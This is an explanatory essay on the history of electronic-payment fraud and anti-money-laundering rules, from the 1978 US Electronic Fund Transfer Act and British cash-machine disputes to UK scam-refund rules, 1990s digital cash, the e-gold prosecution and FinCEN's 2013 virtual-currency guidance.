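It is harder to date when electronic-payment fraud became routine. No national figure for EFT fraud seems to survive from before the Act, probably because nobody was collecting one. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco acknowledged in *Computer Money* (March 1977) that some people in the market still doubted electronic money would last, partly because they saw so little of it in use. Trade surveys counted just under 10,000 cash machines at the end of 1978 and about 60,000 in 1985. The Bureau of Justice Statistics later estimated that banks lost between $70 million and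 $100 million to cash-machine fraud in 1983, or three or four cents of every $100 of the $262 billion the machines handled. The summary of *Statement of James Knapp Before the Senate Subcommittee on Consumer Affairs*, which Knapp, of the Justice Department, gave in May 1983, mentions losses in electronic transfers alongside the surge in card fraud.

The crime therefore became routine in the early 1980s, perhaps two to five years after the Act. Nobody can show that losses would have been higher without the Act. Knapp also thought that the Act's criminal provisions, unlike its rules on who pays, needed widening to cover counterfeit cards.

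The Act would not have covered the most spectacular electronic theft of the time, because it excluded wire transfers and the money did not come from a consumer's account. On 25 October 1978, sixteen days before Carter signed the Act, the computer consultant Stanley Rifkin telephoned the wire room of Security Pacific National Bank in Los Angeles, gave the day's security code and persuaded a clerk to wire $10.2 million out of the bank. Congress had decided who would pay for card theft, a crime it already knew, in a product that most Americans had not yet used.

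### Britain and the burden of proof

Britain had cash machines from 1967 but no comparable law. Each bank set its own terms, which commonly made customers responsible for any withdrawal made with their card and number. In 1992 the banks adopted a voluntary code that limited a customer's loss to £50, unless the customer had acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A similar limit did not become law for payments generally until 2009, when Britain implemented a European directive.

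Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) that the difference had affected how well banks guarded their systems. He found that most frauds came from sloppy procedures and dishonest insiders, and that few required breaking a code. When British customers complained of withdrawals they had not made, banks told them that they were mistaken or lying, or that a relative had used the card. Some insiders took advantage of this. A maintenance engineer at a Scottish bank fitted a small computer inside a cash machine, recorded customers' account details and PINs, and made counterfeit cards. The bank dismissed the complaints, so they did not lead it to the engineer.

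American banks could not dismiss complaints so easily. Anderson traced the change to federal refund rules and to a New York case in which the judge believed a customer over Citibank, which insisted that its machines were right. Customers' false claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year, according to Anderson, and the duty to refund encouraged banks to install cameras and improve security.

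The mechanism is persuasive, and the changes in Britain's official error estimate support it particularly well. Before customers went to court, the British minister responsible for banking claimed that the systems wrongly processed one transaction in 1.5 million. Under pressure from the customers' lawyers, the estimated error rate rose to one in 250,000, then one in 100,000, and finally one in 34,000. Neither the banks nor the government had much reason to check the figure until somebody challenged it.

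The evidence that American banks were safer overall is weaker. Anderson collected cases and did not compare loss rates for similar banks in the two countries. Anderson also worked as an expert for customers in disputes like these, so the British failures that came to light were likely to be bad ones. Bearing the loss also does not always produce the strongest security, because a bank has a financial reason to prevent fraud only when prevention costs less than the fraud. American banks moved to chip cards around 2015, roughly a decade after British banks, although federal law had made them bear most card losses throughout.

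The legal contrast was also less sharp than it appeared. In May 1993, British banks facing a group action by customers formally admitted that the burden of proof lay on them and that a computer entry alone did not prove a customer had made a withdrawal. Some courts trusted the computer records anyway. *Card Fraud and Computer Evidence* (Anderson, 1994) describes one such case, in which magistrates convicted John Munden, a policeman, of attempted fraud after he complained to the Halifax Building Society about withdrawals from his account. He cleared his name only in 1996, after the Halifax refused to let a defence expert examine its systems.

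### When the customer sends the money

All of these rules concern withdrawals that the customer did not make, but in authorised push payment (APP) fraud the customer is tricked into making the payment. A caller might pose as the bank's fraud department and tell the victim to move savings to a "safe account", or a seller might take payment for a car that does not exist. The customer uses the correct password, and the payment system works as designed.

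British law gave such victims very little protection. Fiona Philipp and her husband sent £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates in 2018, after a fraudster convinced them they were helping an investigation. Philipp sued her bank, Barclays, for carrying out the instructions. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that a bank has no general duty to question a customer's clear instruction, even if a criminal has deceived the customer.

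The consumer group Which? had raised the problem in September 2016 with a "super-complaint", a procedure that obliges a regulator to respond. The group argued that banks had little reason to stop such payments because they did not bear the losses. In December the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which oversees British payment networks, declined to make banks liable and asked the industry for better data. The industry's first full count, for 2017, came to £236 million. Most of these transfers go through Faster Payments, a network that moves money within seconds. It started in 2008, so criminals had years to learn to use it before anyone published a total.

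In May 2019 several large banks adopted a voluntary code that promised refunds to victims who had taken reasonable care. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, reports that the code covered about 90 percent of relevant transactions by 2022. Members refunded 68 percent of their customers' losses in 2023. Firms outside the code refunded 17 percent, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee.

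The figures below come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the banks' trade association, and, for the first half of 2026, from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

| Period | APP losses | Cases | Share returned to victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £420.7m | 154,614 | 42% |
| 2021 | £583.2m | 195,996 | 44% |
| 2022 | £485.2m | 207,372 | 59% |
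| 2023 | £459.7m | 232,427 | 62% |
| 2024 | £484.0m | 231,474 | 56% |
| 2025 | £576.4m | 248,070 | 61% |
| First half of 2026 | £316m | 138,345 | 65% |

Refunds became compulsory on 7 October 2024, eight years after the complaint. A victim's bank must normally refund the money within five business days, and the bank that received the payment bears half the cost. The second duty was the larger change, because the receiving bank, which holds the account of the criminal or of someone moving money for the criminal, had generally paid nothing before. Unless a customer's vulnerability made the scam hard to resist, banks can refuse a customer who did not take enough care and can withhold up to £100 of a claim. The limit is £85,000 a claim. According to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, the regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 and lowered it after concerns from parts of the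 banking industry. The lower limit seems to matter little, since Frontier found it still covers more than 95 percent of the refundable money.

These rules were reactive by any definition. Britain introduced a voluntary code two years after the first annual count of the fraud, and a binding rule five years after that.

### Did the refunds reduce the fraud?

Whether scams have fallen under the rules depends so far on how one dates them. Frontier, which dated each scam by when the victim paid, found that the value of scams over Faster Payments was about 21 percent lower in the first year of the rules than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. UK Finance, which dated each scam by when the bank closed the claim, found that APP losses rose 19 percent in 2025. A payment into a fake investment in early 2024 that the victim recognised as a scam in 2025 therefore appears in different years in the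 two sets of figures.

Frontier's method is better for judging a rule that started on a particular day, but it undercounts scams in the latest months because some victims have not yet noticed them. UK Finance (2026) made this objection on the day the evaluation came out. Frontier accepts that it cannot yet measure the effect on slow scams, but says the two sources agree once it leaves out investment scams and counts by claim date.

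Delay probably does not explain everything, though. Victims usually notice quickly when goods do not arrive, yet purchase scam losses in the first half of 2026 were £66 million, more than half the £118 million lost in all of 2025. Total APP losses in that half-year were 22 percent higher than a year earlier. UK Finance's figures include payments that the refund rules do not cover, such as transfers abroad, so they are a better guide to the size of the problem than to how well the rules work.

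Some of the fraud has probably moved to payments the scheme does not cover. Which? (2026) pointed to sharp increases in scams that use two of these, transfers abroad and transfers between accounts at the same bank. Frontier put the extra losses from international scams at £39 million a year, though it could not say how much of that the rules had caused. Its central estimate is that the rules have a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year, after banks' extra costs of £44 million to £56 million. If the rules caused the whole rise in international scams, and if slow scams fell as much as the others, the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier still thinks the rules have a net benefit, because scams would probably have grown without them.

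The rules applied to every firm at once, so there is no control group to show whether they reduced fraud. Fraud fell most at the firms that had the most beforehand. That fits the theory that firms respond to costs, but a firm with an unusually bad year often improves the next year anyway. The effect on victims is clearer. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, banks now refund 97 percent of the money in claims that the rules cover. The regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) scheduled a formal consultation for December 2026 on changes to the rules.

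### The same gap in the United States

The American definition of 1978 has the same gap, and its distinction can look arbitrary. Under 2021 CFPB guidance, if a fraudster tricks a customer into revealing a password and then makes the transfer, it counts as unauthorised and the bank must refund it. If the fraudster instead persuades the customer to make the transfer, the Act does not require a refund.

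The question became pressing with Zelle, an instant-payment network that large American banks own and launched in 2017. Customers of four banks reported about 193,000 scams of this kind, worth $213.8 million, in 2021 and the first half of 2022, according to data that Senator Elizabeth Warren's office published in October 2022. The banks refunded the money in about 3,500 cases. In 2023 Zelle's members began voluntarily refunding some victims of impersonation scams. A 2024 bill would have extended the Act to payments that customers make because of fraud, but that Congress ended without passing it.

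Regulators tried to use existing law instead. In December 2024 the CFPB sued Zelle's operator and three of its owner banks, alleging that the banks' customers had lost more than $870 million over seven years. The bureau relied partly on the Act's duty to investigate errors. It dropped the case in March 2025, under a new administration. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the operator in August 2025 over weak safeguards. Scams made up 22.4 percent of fraud dollars, according to PYMNTS's *Scams Capture 22.4% of Fraud Dollars as Banks Adjust Defenses* (2026).

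The American banks argue that a duty to refund would encourage carelessness and false claims. They also say it would make them pay for lies that customers hear on the telephone or read on social media. The British results so far count against the first argument. Frontier found no evidence that customers' behaviour had changed the amount of fraud, and the PSR reported no sign of the recklessness that some had predicted. However, only 24 percent of British consumers knew about the policy, and the rest could hardly have become careless because of it.

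The second argument is stronger. In 2025, 66 percent of British cases began online and another 17 percent by telephone or text message. The firms that carried those messages owed the victims nothing under the refund rules. Supporters of refunds can reply that the victim's bank is the last firm able to stop the payment, and that the receiving bank chose to open the criminal's account. Both points can be true, and UK Finance itself asks for duties on technology and telephone companies in addition to the banks' own.

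## What came of the 1990s rules on digital cash?

In the mid-1990s officials studied forms of money that hardly anyone held yet and tried to work out how criminals would launder with them, a harder task than Congress had attempted with the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. FATF adopted a one-sentence global standard in 1996, and the European Union adopted a detailed law in 2000. Most of these products soon failed, and criminals took up a different payment system that no regulator clearly supervised.

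### Money that no bank would see

Mondex was a British plastic card with a chip that stored money. NatWest and Midland banks began testing it in Swindon in July 1995. A customer loaded the card at a cash machine or through a special telephone, and could then pay a shop or move money straight onto a friend's card without a bank's approval. *Cyberlaundering* (Welling and Rickman, 1998) explains that users could look up their last ten transactions, but the system's reports gave amounts and no names.

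DigiCash, a Dutch company, sold internet cash in which each coin was a number. The customer's computer generated a long serial number and sent it to the bank, which took the money from the customer's account and added a digital signature to show that the coin was good. The customer sent the signed number to a shop, which passed it to the bank. The bank checked that nobody had spent it before and credited the shop.

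David Chaum, the cryptographer who founded DigiCash, had found a way to keep the bank from linking the customer to the purchase. Before sending a coin's serial number to the bank, the customer's computer multiplied it by a disguising factor made from a secret random number. After the bank signed the result, the computer removed the factor, which left a valid signature on a serial number the bank had never seen. When the coin came back, the bank could tell that it was genuine but not who had withdrawn it.

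Cash can change hands outside the reach of AML rules, but it is heavy. A million dollars in $20 notes weighs about 50 kilograms, and a drug dealer has to get it into a bank or across a border. FATF worried that digital cash systems could combine the speed of a wire transfer with the anonymity of cash. Officials talked about losing their "choke points", the banks that money generally had to pass through and where investigators could find records.

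### What the forecasters expected

One early forecast appears in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Information Technologies for the Control of Money Laundering* (1995), though a Senate subcommittee had requested the report to learn whether computers could pick suspicious payments out of daily wire transfers. The Office, which advised Congress on technology, estimated that about one transfer in 2,000 involved laundering and concluded that continuous screening would not work.

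The Office covered digital cash in a three-page box near the end of its report. It expected the use of digital cash to grow dramatically within several years. It reasoned that if a smart card could hold millions of dollars, a year of drug revenue might fit in a wallet, and reports of large cash deposits might become irrelevant. It also included DigiCash's reply that only the buyer was anonymous. According to DigiCash, a drug dealer who took payment in digital coins would have to bring them to a bank after a single use, and any customer who cooperated with the police could identify the dealer.

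The Office proposed no rules for digital cash, whose effects it called highly uncertain. It thought existing laws "may suffice", since transfers above $10,000 could generate a record as cash deposits already did. It advised Congress to decide deliberately whether any new law on wire transfers should cover digital money, rather than include it by accident. This advice was sensible, but it hardly counts as a warning that Congress ignored.

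FinCEN was more worried. "Color us nervous," its director, Stanley Morris, told Washington Technology's *Digital Cash* in July 1995. In his example, a drug user pays a dealer from a government welfare card that doubles as a smart card, and the dealer sends the money to Colombia over the internet without going through a bank. Morris knew of no such case but thought one could occur within a year. In American Banker's *Electronic Commerce Seen Ushering in New World of Crime*, he was sure that new crimes would come but admitted he was baffled about what form they would take.

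FinCEN held a colloquium on "cyberpayments" at New York University's law school in September 1995 and prepared an introductory survey of the systems. FATF later reprinted a chart from the survey comparing current payment systems with the new ones. It showed banks dominating wire transfers and cheques dominating consumer payments under the current systems, whereas under the new ones people would send money from personal computers and "cybercurrency" would dominate consumer payments. The chart was labelled as a set of simplified generalisations, but it shows how large a change officials were preparing for.

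In 1997 FinCEN asked RAND, an American research institute, to run an exercise on the same question. Participants came from the executive branch, Congress, universities, and the banking and cyberpayment industries. They had to describe the cyberpayment systems, identify the features that should worry law enforcement, list the policy issues that needed settling, and draw up action plans matching recommendations to possible abuses. In such exercises, RAND usually had participants work through an imagined future crisis, then return to the present and decide what would have prevented it.

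Sarah Welling, a law professor who led a group at the exercise, and Andy Rickman, who also attended, used some of its scenes in their article. In these scenes, police raid a drug dealer's house in 2003 and find $5 million of electronic cash on a computer. In 2004 they catch six couriers with several hundred high-value smart cards in their luggage. Meanwhile, the head of the gang sends money to Europe by swiping a card through a mobile phone.

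*Cyberpayments and Money Laundering* (Molander, Mussington and Wilson, 1998) reports that the participants thought it too early to draft comprehensive rules. They wanted industry and governments to act together promptly by discussing standards and watching closely for abuse. A second exercise, described in *Exploring Money Laundering Vulnerabilities Through Emerging Cyberspace Technologies* (Mussington, Wilson and Molander, 1998), took the discussion to the Caribbean and added internet banking and gambling.

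### One sentence from FATF

FATF had already adopted a rule by then. In June 1996, under the US presidency of 1995–96, FATF revised its Forty Recommendations for the first time. *The Forty Recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force on Money Laundering* (1996) included a new Recommendation 13, under which countries were to pay special attention to laundering threats in "new or developing technologies that might favour anonymity" and take measures "if needed". FinCEN's *FATF Updates Anti-Money Laundering Standards* (1996) linked this recommendation to cyberpayments, and FATF's president, Ronald Noble, praised the organisation's ability to "assess future contingencies".

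FATF looked closely at the technology only after adopting the rule. Morris chaired a meeting of experts in Paris on 19 and 20 November 1996. FATF had invited all the major e-money providers, and four gave presentations: Mondex, the American internet-payment firm CyberCash, and the companies that processed payments for Portuguese and Dutch banks. The experts concluded that no single design feature would attract launderers, and that the risk depended on how much value a card could hold, whether cards worked with internet systems, whether one person could pay another directly, whether any intermediary remained, and what records it kept. They expected launderers to get round any limit by spreading money over several cards, names and issuers, much as they already got round cash reports.

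The experts knew of no laundering through these systems, so they judged it "premature to consider prescriptive solutions to theoretical problems". They still wanted effective measures in place before criminals began to abuse the systems.

Morris made the same case to engineers in IEEE Spectrum's *Crime and Prevention*. The aim was to "inoculate these new systems against crime and misuse" as far as possible while letting them grow. One sentence seems to contradict this restraint by calling prescriptive solutions to theoretical problems "necessary". That is almost certainly a misprint for "premature", the word in the FATF report. Morris earlier criticises governments for fighting potential threats with burdens that do not fit the industry, and the sentence after the misprint, which begins with "Still", argues against putting off the discussion.

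### The industry's reply

The companies answered that there was no laundering to prevent. American Banker's *Money Laundering and the Net* quoted Anne Friedman, a Chase Manhattan vice president: "Right now, there is so little money in these types of systems." One research firm expected online sales of $7.3 billion in 2000, while estimates of the money laundered each year ran to hundreds of billions. Richard Insley of Signet Banking thought a smuggler would do far better with a suitcase. FinCEN's own spokeswoman said the agency knew of no laundering through the new systems.

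Visa, which banks owned, also warned Congress about costs. Rosalind Fisher, a Visa executive, told a House hearing in July 1995 that new regulation could bring some products to a "premature death", according to the Roanoke Times. Fisher cited a Federal Reserve rule that might force a vending machine to print a receipt for a 75-cent soda. But Fisher also wanted Congress to let only supervised institutions offer electronic money, which would have suited Visa's member banks and shut out many newcomers. The chairman, Michael Castle, thought Congress should wait but be ready to move quickly. A critic writing for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to the Treasury's meetings on principle and expected any middle ground between privacy and total surveillance to collapse.

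The industry was right that digital cash was not being used for laundering in 1996, but Morris and FATF had never claimed that it was. They disagreed with the industry about when to build in safeguards. FATF's experts thought that acting after launch would be "neither efficient nor cost effective", because a company would then have to rebuild a working system. That argument depends on knowing which systems will survive, since most of the effort is wasted if a regulator has ten products redesigned and nine of them fail.

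Issuers also capped the amount on each card for their own protection, which limited what a launderer could do. If someone forged Mondex money, the issuer would bear the loss, and this made issuers careful, as it had with cash machines. The American version was to hold at most $1,000, so laundering a million dollars would have taken at least a thousand cards. A CyberCash executive put the typical limit on such products at about $100.

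### From Recommendation 13 to Recommendation 15

Recommendation 13 came before anyone had reported the crime it concerned. It demanded so little that a country could do nothing and say that no action had been needed.

FATF made its 1990s rule more demanding in two steps. In 2003 it renumbered the rule as Recommendation 8, addressed it to financial institutions instead of countries, and told them to have procedures for customers they never met in person. In 2012 the rule became Recommendation 15, and FATF dropped the reference to anonymity. Countries and financial institutions must now identify the laundering risks of new products, delivery methods and technologies. Financial institutions must do so before launch and then take steps to reduce the risks. In 2018 FATF added virtual assets, its term for cryptocurrencies and similar digital stores of value.

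The 2012 version comes close to what Morris wanted, because it makes firms assess the risks while they can still change the design cheaply. An obvious weakness is that the firm assesses its own product and has an interest in finding the risks manageable. The duty also falls only on firms that the law already counts as financial institutions, so a start-up that doesn't think it is one will not write an assessment.

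### Why the products failed

Few customers wanted the products. Mondex ended its Swindon trial in 1998. In New York, Chase and Citibank tested Mondex and a rival Visa card together on the Upper West Side, and they ended the test at the end of that year. DigiCash filed for bankruptcy in November 1998, and CyberCash did the same in 2001.

Digital cash solved a problem that most shoppers did not have. Shops needed special terminals to accept it, and people already carried cash and cards. Online, an American who typed a credit-card number into a website could lose at most $50 to fraud under the 1970 law, whereas the owner of a digital coin could lose its full value, as with a banknote. That limit probably had more influence on how people paid online than anything officials said about digital cash.

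Nobody can therefore credit Recommendation 13 with keeping launderers off Mondex. The forecasters had predicted what criminals would do once the systems became popular. The systems never became popular, so the prediction was never tested.

### The system criminals chose

In 1996, the year of Recommendation 13 and the Paris meeting, a Florida cancer doctor named Douglas Jackson launched e-gold. Customers held balances in grams of gold, which the company said it backed with metal in vaults. They bought e-gold from exchange businesses with ordinary money and could send it to another account over the internet in seconds. The recipient could then sell it. According to Finextra, opening an account required only a valid e-mail address. The system suited fraudsters because victims could not reverse a payment as they could with a credit card.

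By 2006 users were moving about $2 billion a year through e-gold, and criminals had adopted it well before then. In October 2004 the Secret Service arrested members of Shadowcrew, an online market for stolen card numbers, some of whom paid each other in e-gold. It is reasonable to date routine criminal use to 2004 at the latest. When prosecutors finally brought charges, they called e-gold a preferred means of payment for identity thieves, online scammers and sellers of child pornography, a description Jackson disputed.

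The forecasters had worried most about payments without an intermediary, but e-gold had one. Every transfer passed through the company's computers, which recorded it, so the company could have served as a choke point as well as any bank. It did not check its customers' identities because no regulator had clearly told it to.

FATF's experts nearly foresaw this in 1996. They noted that firms outside the existing rules might offer e-money, and that the minimal customer records would attract criminals. They also warned that regulators who defined the new systems by company rather than by characteristics might not recognise some of them until much later. E-gold was not one of the four companies that presented in Paris.

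### Why the case took until 2007

The Secret Service raided e-gold in 2005, but prosecutors brought no charges then, according to Reason's *Testing Medal* (2007). By January 2006 the government had filed a case in Washington against e-gold's operating company. A Financial Cryptography blog post about the filings, *G&SR / e-gold case in Washington DC court* (2006), shows that the case already relied on the licensing requirement for money transmitters. A grand jury indicted two companies and their owners in April 2007, according to the Department of Justice's *Digital Currency Business E-Gold Indicted for Money Laundering and Illegal Money Transmitting* (2007).

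The charges, which the indictment in the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. E-Gold, Ltd* (2007) lists, included conspiracy to launder money, breach of the District of Columbia's licensing law, and breach of section 1960 of the federal criminal code. Section 1960 punishes running an unlicensed money transmitting business with up to five years in prison. It has three branches, and a prosecutor needs only one:

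- The business lacks a licence in a state that makes operating without one a crime.
- The business has not met the federal duty to register with the Treasury.
- The business moves money that it knows to be criminal.

All of this law predated Jackson's prosecution. Congress passed section 1960 in 1992, added the registration duty in 1994, and gave the section its modern form in the PATRIOT Act of October 2001. Before the 2001 amendment, prosecutors would have had to show that Jackson knew the business was operating illegally, but afterwards they no longer had to prove that the owner knew a licence was necessary.

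It was still unclear whether e-gold transmitted money at all. FinCEN's regulation defined a money transmitter as a business that accepted currency, or funds denominated in currency, and e-gold accounts were in grams of metal. FinCEN did not extend the definition to other value that substitutes for currency until 2011. On the state branch of section 1960, the law journal article *One-hour Money Laundering* points to open questions about where prosecutors could bring a case and whether the law reached transmitters outside the United States. Jackson ran e-gold from Florida, but its issuing company was registered on the Caribbean island of Nevis.

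The defendants argued that the law covered only businesses that handled cash. In May 2008 the judge rejected this argument in *U.S. v. E-Gold, Ltd* (Collyer, 2008), holding that a business can clearly transmit money without limiting itself to cash, and that doing so without a licence is a crime. The court accepted the law's extension to digital currency, whereas the Supreme Court had refused to extend the mail fraud law to stolen cards in the 1974 case. Two months later the companies and three directors pleaded guilty, according to the Department of Justice's *Digital Currency Business E-Gold Pleads Guilty to Money Laundering* (2008).

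The extension therefore came after the crime, by at least four years if the rule is dated from the judge's ruling. Legal doubt explains much of the delay but probably not all of it, because FinCEN wrote the regulation itself and could have amended it at any time after 1999. After September 2001, money-laundering officials had terrorist finance to deal with, and the digital-cash companies they had studied were mostly gone.

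Jackson received a light sentence of three years of supervision, including six months of home detention, and 300 hours of community service. E-gold closed, and some of its business moved abroad. New York prosecutors had charged Arthur Budovsky in 2006 over an unlicensed business exchanging e-gold. He went on to run Liberty Reserve, a similar system in Costa Rica. American prosecutors shut it down in 2013 and alleged that it had laundered $6 billion. This sequence fits well with Kane's regulatory dialectic, in which each rule prompts a way around it.

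### Europe writes the detailed rules

The European Union regulated electronic money, a step the Americans had called premature. The European Commission proposed the E-Money Directive in July 1998, the EU adopted it in September 2000, and member states had to put it into national law by April 2002. The directive was mainly about keeping issuers solvent, but it also applied the EU's laundering rules to them, so e-money companies had to identify customers and report suspicions much as banks did.

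The Directive created a new kind of licensed firm, the electronic money institution. These firms had to return customers' money on request and keep it in safe, easily sold assets. They could not lend, and could do almost nothing except issue e-money and provide closely related services. In 2009 the EU replaced the Directive with one that was less strict for issuers.

| | Directive of 2000 | Directive of 2009 |
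|---|---|---|
| Starting capital | €1 million | €350,000 |
| Continuing capital | 2% of e-money in circulation | 2% of e-money in circulation |
| Other business | Only closely related services | Allowed |
| Credit to customers | None | Limited credit linked to payments |
| Optional waiver for small issuers | Normally up to €5 million in circulation and €150 per card or device | Up to €5 million in circulation |

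The case against the first Directive is that few firms used it. When the Commission proposed its replacement in 2008, about twenty institutions in the EU held a full licence, and just over a hundred smaller ones operated under national waivers. About €1 billion of e-money was in circulation, compared with more than €600 billion in cash. PayPal, the most successful newcomer, took a British e-money licence in 2004 and switched to a Luxembourg banking licence in 2007.

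The drafting was partly to blame. The ban on other business meant that a telephone company or retailer had to set up a separate firm to issue e-money. The definition required value to be "stored on an electronic device", which fits a Mondex card better than an account on a company's server, and regulators argued about whether such accounts counted. Mobile operators did not know for years whether prepaid phone credit made them e-money issuers. The drafters had described cards like Mondex, whose main trials were over by the time the law applied. The Commission's own review found that parts of the law held back the market, and the 2009 Directive explicitly covers money stored on a server.

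The Directive still has a reasonable defence. Mondex and DigiCash failed before it existed, in countries with no such law, so low demand explains at least part of the low uptake. The alternative in Europe was also stricter. In 1994 the EU's central bankers had recommended that only banks, which needed €5 million in capital, should issue money on prepaid cards. The Directive let newcomers in with €1 million.

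The drafters also expected to make mistakes, so they required the Commission to review the law by April 2005. This is close to what Romano recommends for laws passed in a crisis. The review was about a year late and the replacement took until 2009, but the EU still corrected its law far faster than FATF corrected its recommendation on charities.

It is unclear how much crime the Directive prevented. No licensed European issuer of those years seems to have become a second e-gold, but this is weak evidence because there were so few of them, with so little money. The Directive also bound only issuers within the EU, so it could have done little about a company on Nevis whose customers needed only an e-mail address.

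After 2009 the number of issuers grew, and by the early 2020s Britain alone had more than two hundred authorised e-money institutions. Lower capital requirements probably helped, although smartphones arrived in the same years. The EU has since reused the licence for stablecoins, which are virtual assets designed to keep a fixed value. Under its 2023 regulation, only banks and e-money institutions may issue a stablecoin tied to a single official currency. Cheaper entry has also had drawbacks. In March 2023 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority wrote to the heads of payment and e-money firms, saying that many firms still lacked strong enough controls, including against financial crime.

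## Did the US guidance of 2013 come before cryptocurrency crime?

The 2013 guidance came about two years after criminals began using Bitcoin. In July 2011, three years after the guilty pleas in the e-gold case, FinCEN rewrote the definition of money transmission, which had been much disputed in that case. Under the new definition, a business transmitted money if it accepted "currency, funds, or other value that substitutes for currency" from one person and sent it to another person or place. On 18 March 2013 FinCEN issued guidance applying this definition to virtual currencies, including Bitcoin. Congress passed no new law and the regulation did not change, so the guidance was an extension, and its rule date is 18 March 2013.

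### Users, exchangers and administrators

Bitcoin is a digital currency that no company issues. Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto described it in 2008 and launched it in January 2009. A network of computers keeps a public record of every payment, and the people who run those computers, called miners, earn new bitcoins for checking them. Hughes and Middlebrook (2014), in *Regulating Cryptocurrencies in the United States*, explain that the record identifies people only by an address. Anyone can trace the coins, but it may be hard to tell who owns them.

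Bitcoin, unlike e-gold, had no firm at its centre on which AML duties could fall. FinCEN therefore placed the duties where people changed bitcoins into ordinary money. In its guidance, FinCEN (2013) sorted people into three groups:

- A user obtains virtual currency to buy goods or services.
- An exchanger is in business to exchange virtual currency for ordinary money or for other virtual currency.
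- An administrator is in business to issue a virtual currency and has the power to redeem it.

Users have no duties under the Bank Secrecy Act. Exchangers and administrators are money transmitters, so they must register with FinCEN, write an anti-money-laundering programme, keep records and report suspicious transactions.

Suppose Anna buys $300 of bitcoin to pay for a website, and Ben sells bitcoin for cash in cafés for a living. Anna is a user and has no duties, even if she buys bitcoin every week. Ben is an exchanger and has 180 days to register. If a customer hands him $12,000 in cash, he must check the customer's identity and report the transaction. If the customer instead offers $6,000 on each of two days and seems to be avoiding the report, Ben must report that as suspicious. When he sends $3,000 or more on a customer's behalf, he must also follow the Travel Rule, which requires him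 to pass on the names of the payer and payee with the transfer.

Ben has these duties even if his business is small. A dealer who changes euros into dollars is outside the rules until a customer exchanges more than $1,000 in a day, but FinCEN's *Bank Secrecy Act Regulations* (2011) set no such minimum for money transmitters. Ben also cannot claim to be a currency dealer, because FinCEN reasoned that virtual currency is not legal tender anywhere. The 2011 rule does exempt individuals who act rarely and not for profit.

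FinCEN's 2013 guidance classed anyone who mined bitcoins and sold them for dollars as a money transmitter. In January 2014 FinCEN corrected this, ruling that miners who sell their own coins for their own purposes are users, not money transmitters.

According to Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Bitcoin FBI and FinCEN Weigh In* (2013), the Bitcoin Foundation, a trade body, accused FinCEN of overreach and said that many people in the Bitcoin community, perhaps most, could not feasibly comply. BitPay, which helped shops accept bitcoins, believed that two exemptions covered it. But in October 2014, FinCEN told a company with a similar business that it was a money transmitter.

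In June 2013, FinCEN's director, Jennifer Shasky Calvery, replied to the critics in *The Virtual Economy* (Shasky Calvery, 2013). She said that firms which complied had nothing to fear from the Treasury and that some exchangers had already registered, but she acknowledged that banks might overreact and turn away honest virtual-currency firms. That was a serious problem because an exchanger without a bank account has no easy way to pay its customers in dollars.

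### What the drafters had in mind

Shasky Calvery (2013) also credited the 2011 rule with foresight. In *Statement of Jennifer Shasky Calvery*, she told senators in November 2013 that FinCEN had begun studying new payment methods several years earlier, and that its 2011 definitions provided "the needed flexibility to accommodate innovation".

The documents from 2009 and 2011 only partly support that account. FinCEN first proposed the phrase about other value in the Federal Register (2009) on 12 May 2009, eighteen weeks after Bitcoin started, when bitcoins had no market price. FinCEN mentioned "electronic currency" among the new products that had prompted questions from businesses, but it explained the phrase about other value as covering firms that accept stored value, such as the balance on a prepaid card, or other equivalents of currency.

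FinCEN gave the same explanation in the preamble to the final rule in July 2011. The preamble also discussed hawalas, informal networks that move money outside the banks, but not virtual currency. Silk Road, an online drug market that took payment only in bitcoins, had been open for six months by then, and in June two senators had publicly asked the government to shut it down. In FinCEN's announcement of the rule, its director, James Freis, emphasised clearer definitions and the inclusion of foreign firms.

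FinCEN said in 2011 that it was not widening the definition of a money transmitter, and it said much the same in a footnote to its 2013 guidance. Yet Shasky Calvery called it a "new, expanded definition" in testimony in November 2013. The old text covered "currency, or funds denominated in currency", which is hard to apply to bitcoins, although a catch-all clause about anyone else in the business of transferring funds might have covered them. FinCEN may have preferred to call the change a clarification because that is easier to defend in court.

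The rules therefore covered cryptocurrency mainly because their wording was broad, but FinCEN had chosen that wording deliberately. In 1997 it held public meetings on whether to define these businesses by the type of company or by what they did. According to the 2009 proposal, it chose activity so that the rules could cover new technologies and services. FATF's experts had favoured a similar approach a year before the meetings. FinCEN did not have Bitcoin in mind in 2011, but its officials had written rules in the 1990s to cover products they knew they could not predict.

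The 2011 rule showed more specific foresight in its treatment of foreign firms. FinCEN recognised that the internet let companies abroad serve American customers, and it extended the duties to any firm doing a substantial part of its business in the United States, "wherever located". It also required such firms to name a US agent to accept legal papers. Two commenters doubted that this was practical, and FinCEN conceded that it might be difficult. E-gold, whose issuer was based in Nevis, had already shown why such a rule could be useful.

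### When Bitcoin crime became routine

The first known criminal uses date from 2011. Silk Road opened in January of that year, according to ICE's *Ross Ulbricht, aka Dread Pirate Roberts, sentenced to life in federal prison*. The hacking group LulzSec bought access to botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and collected nearly $20,000 in bitcoin donations. In June 2011 a thief tried to sell about $7 million worth of bitcoins on Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that became the world's largest, and the price there fell almost to zero.

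The FBI assessed Bitcoin's appeal to criminals in a confidential report dated 24 April 2012, according to SiliconANGLE's *Leaked FBI Report Shows Concern Over Bitcoin’s Attractiveness to Criminals* (2012). The bureau valued the Bitcoin economy at $35 million to $44 million. The Daily Dot reported that the bureau expected cybercriminals to treat Bitcoin in the near term as another option alongside older currencies such as WebMoney, which they had "little reason to abandon". The bureau also worried that Bitcoin could attract human traffickers and terrorists, and it hoped FinCEN would require exchanges to register.

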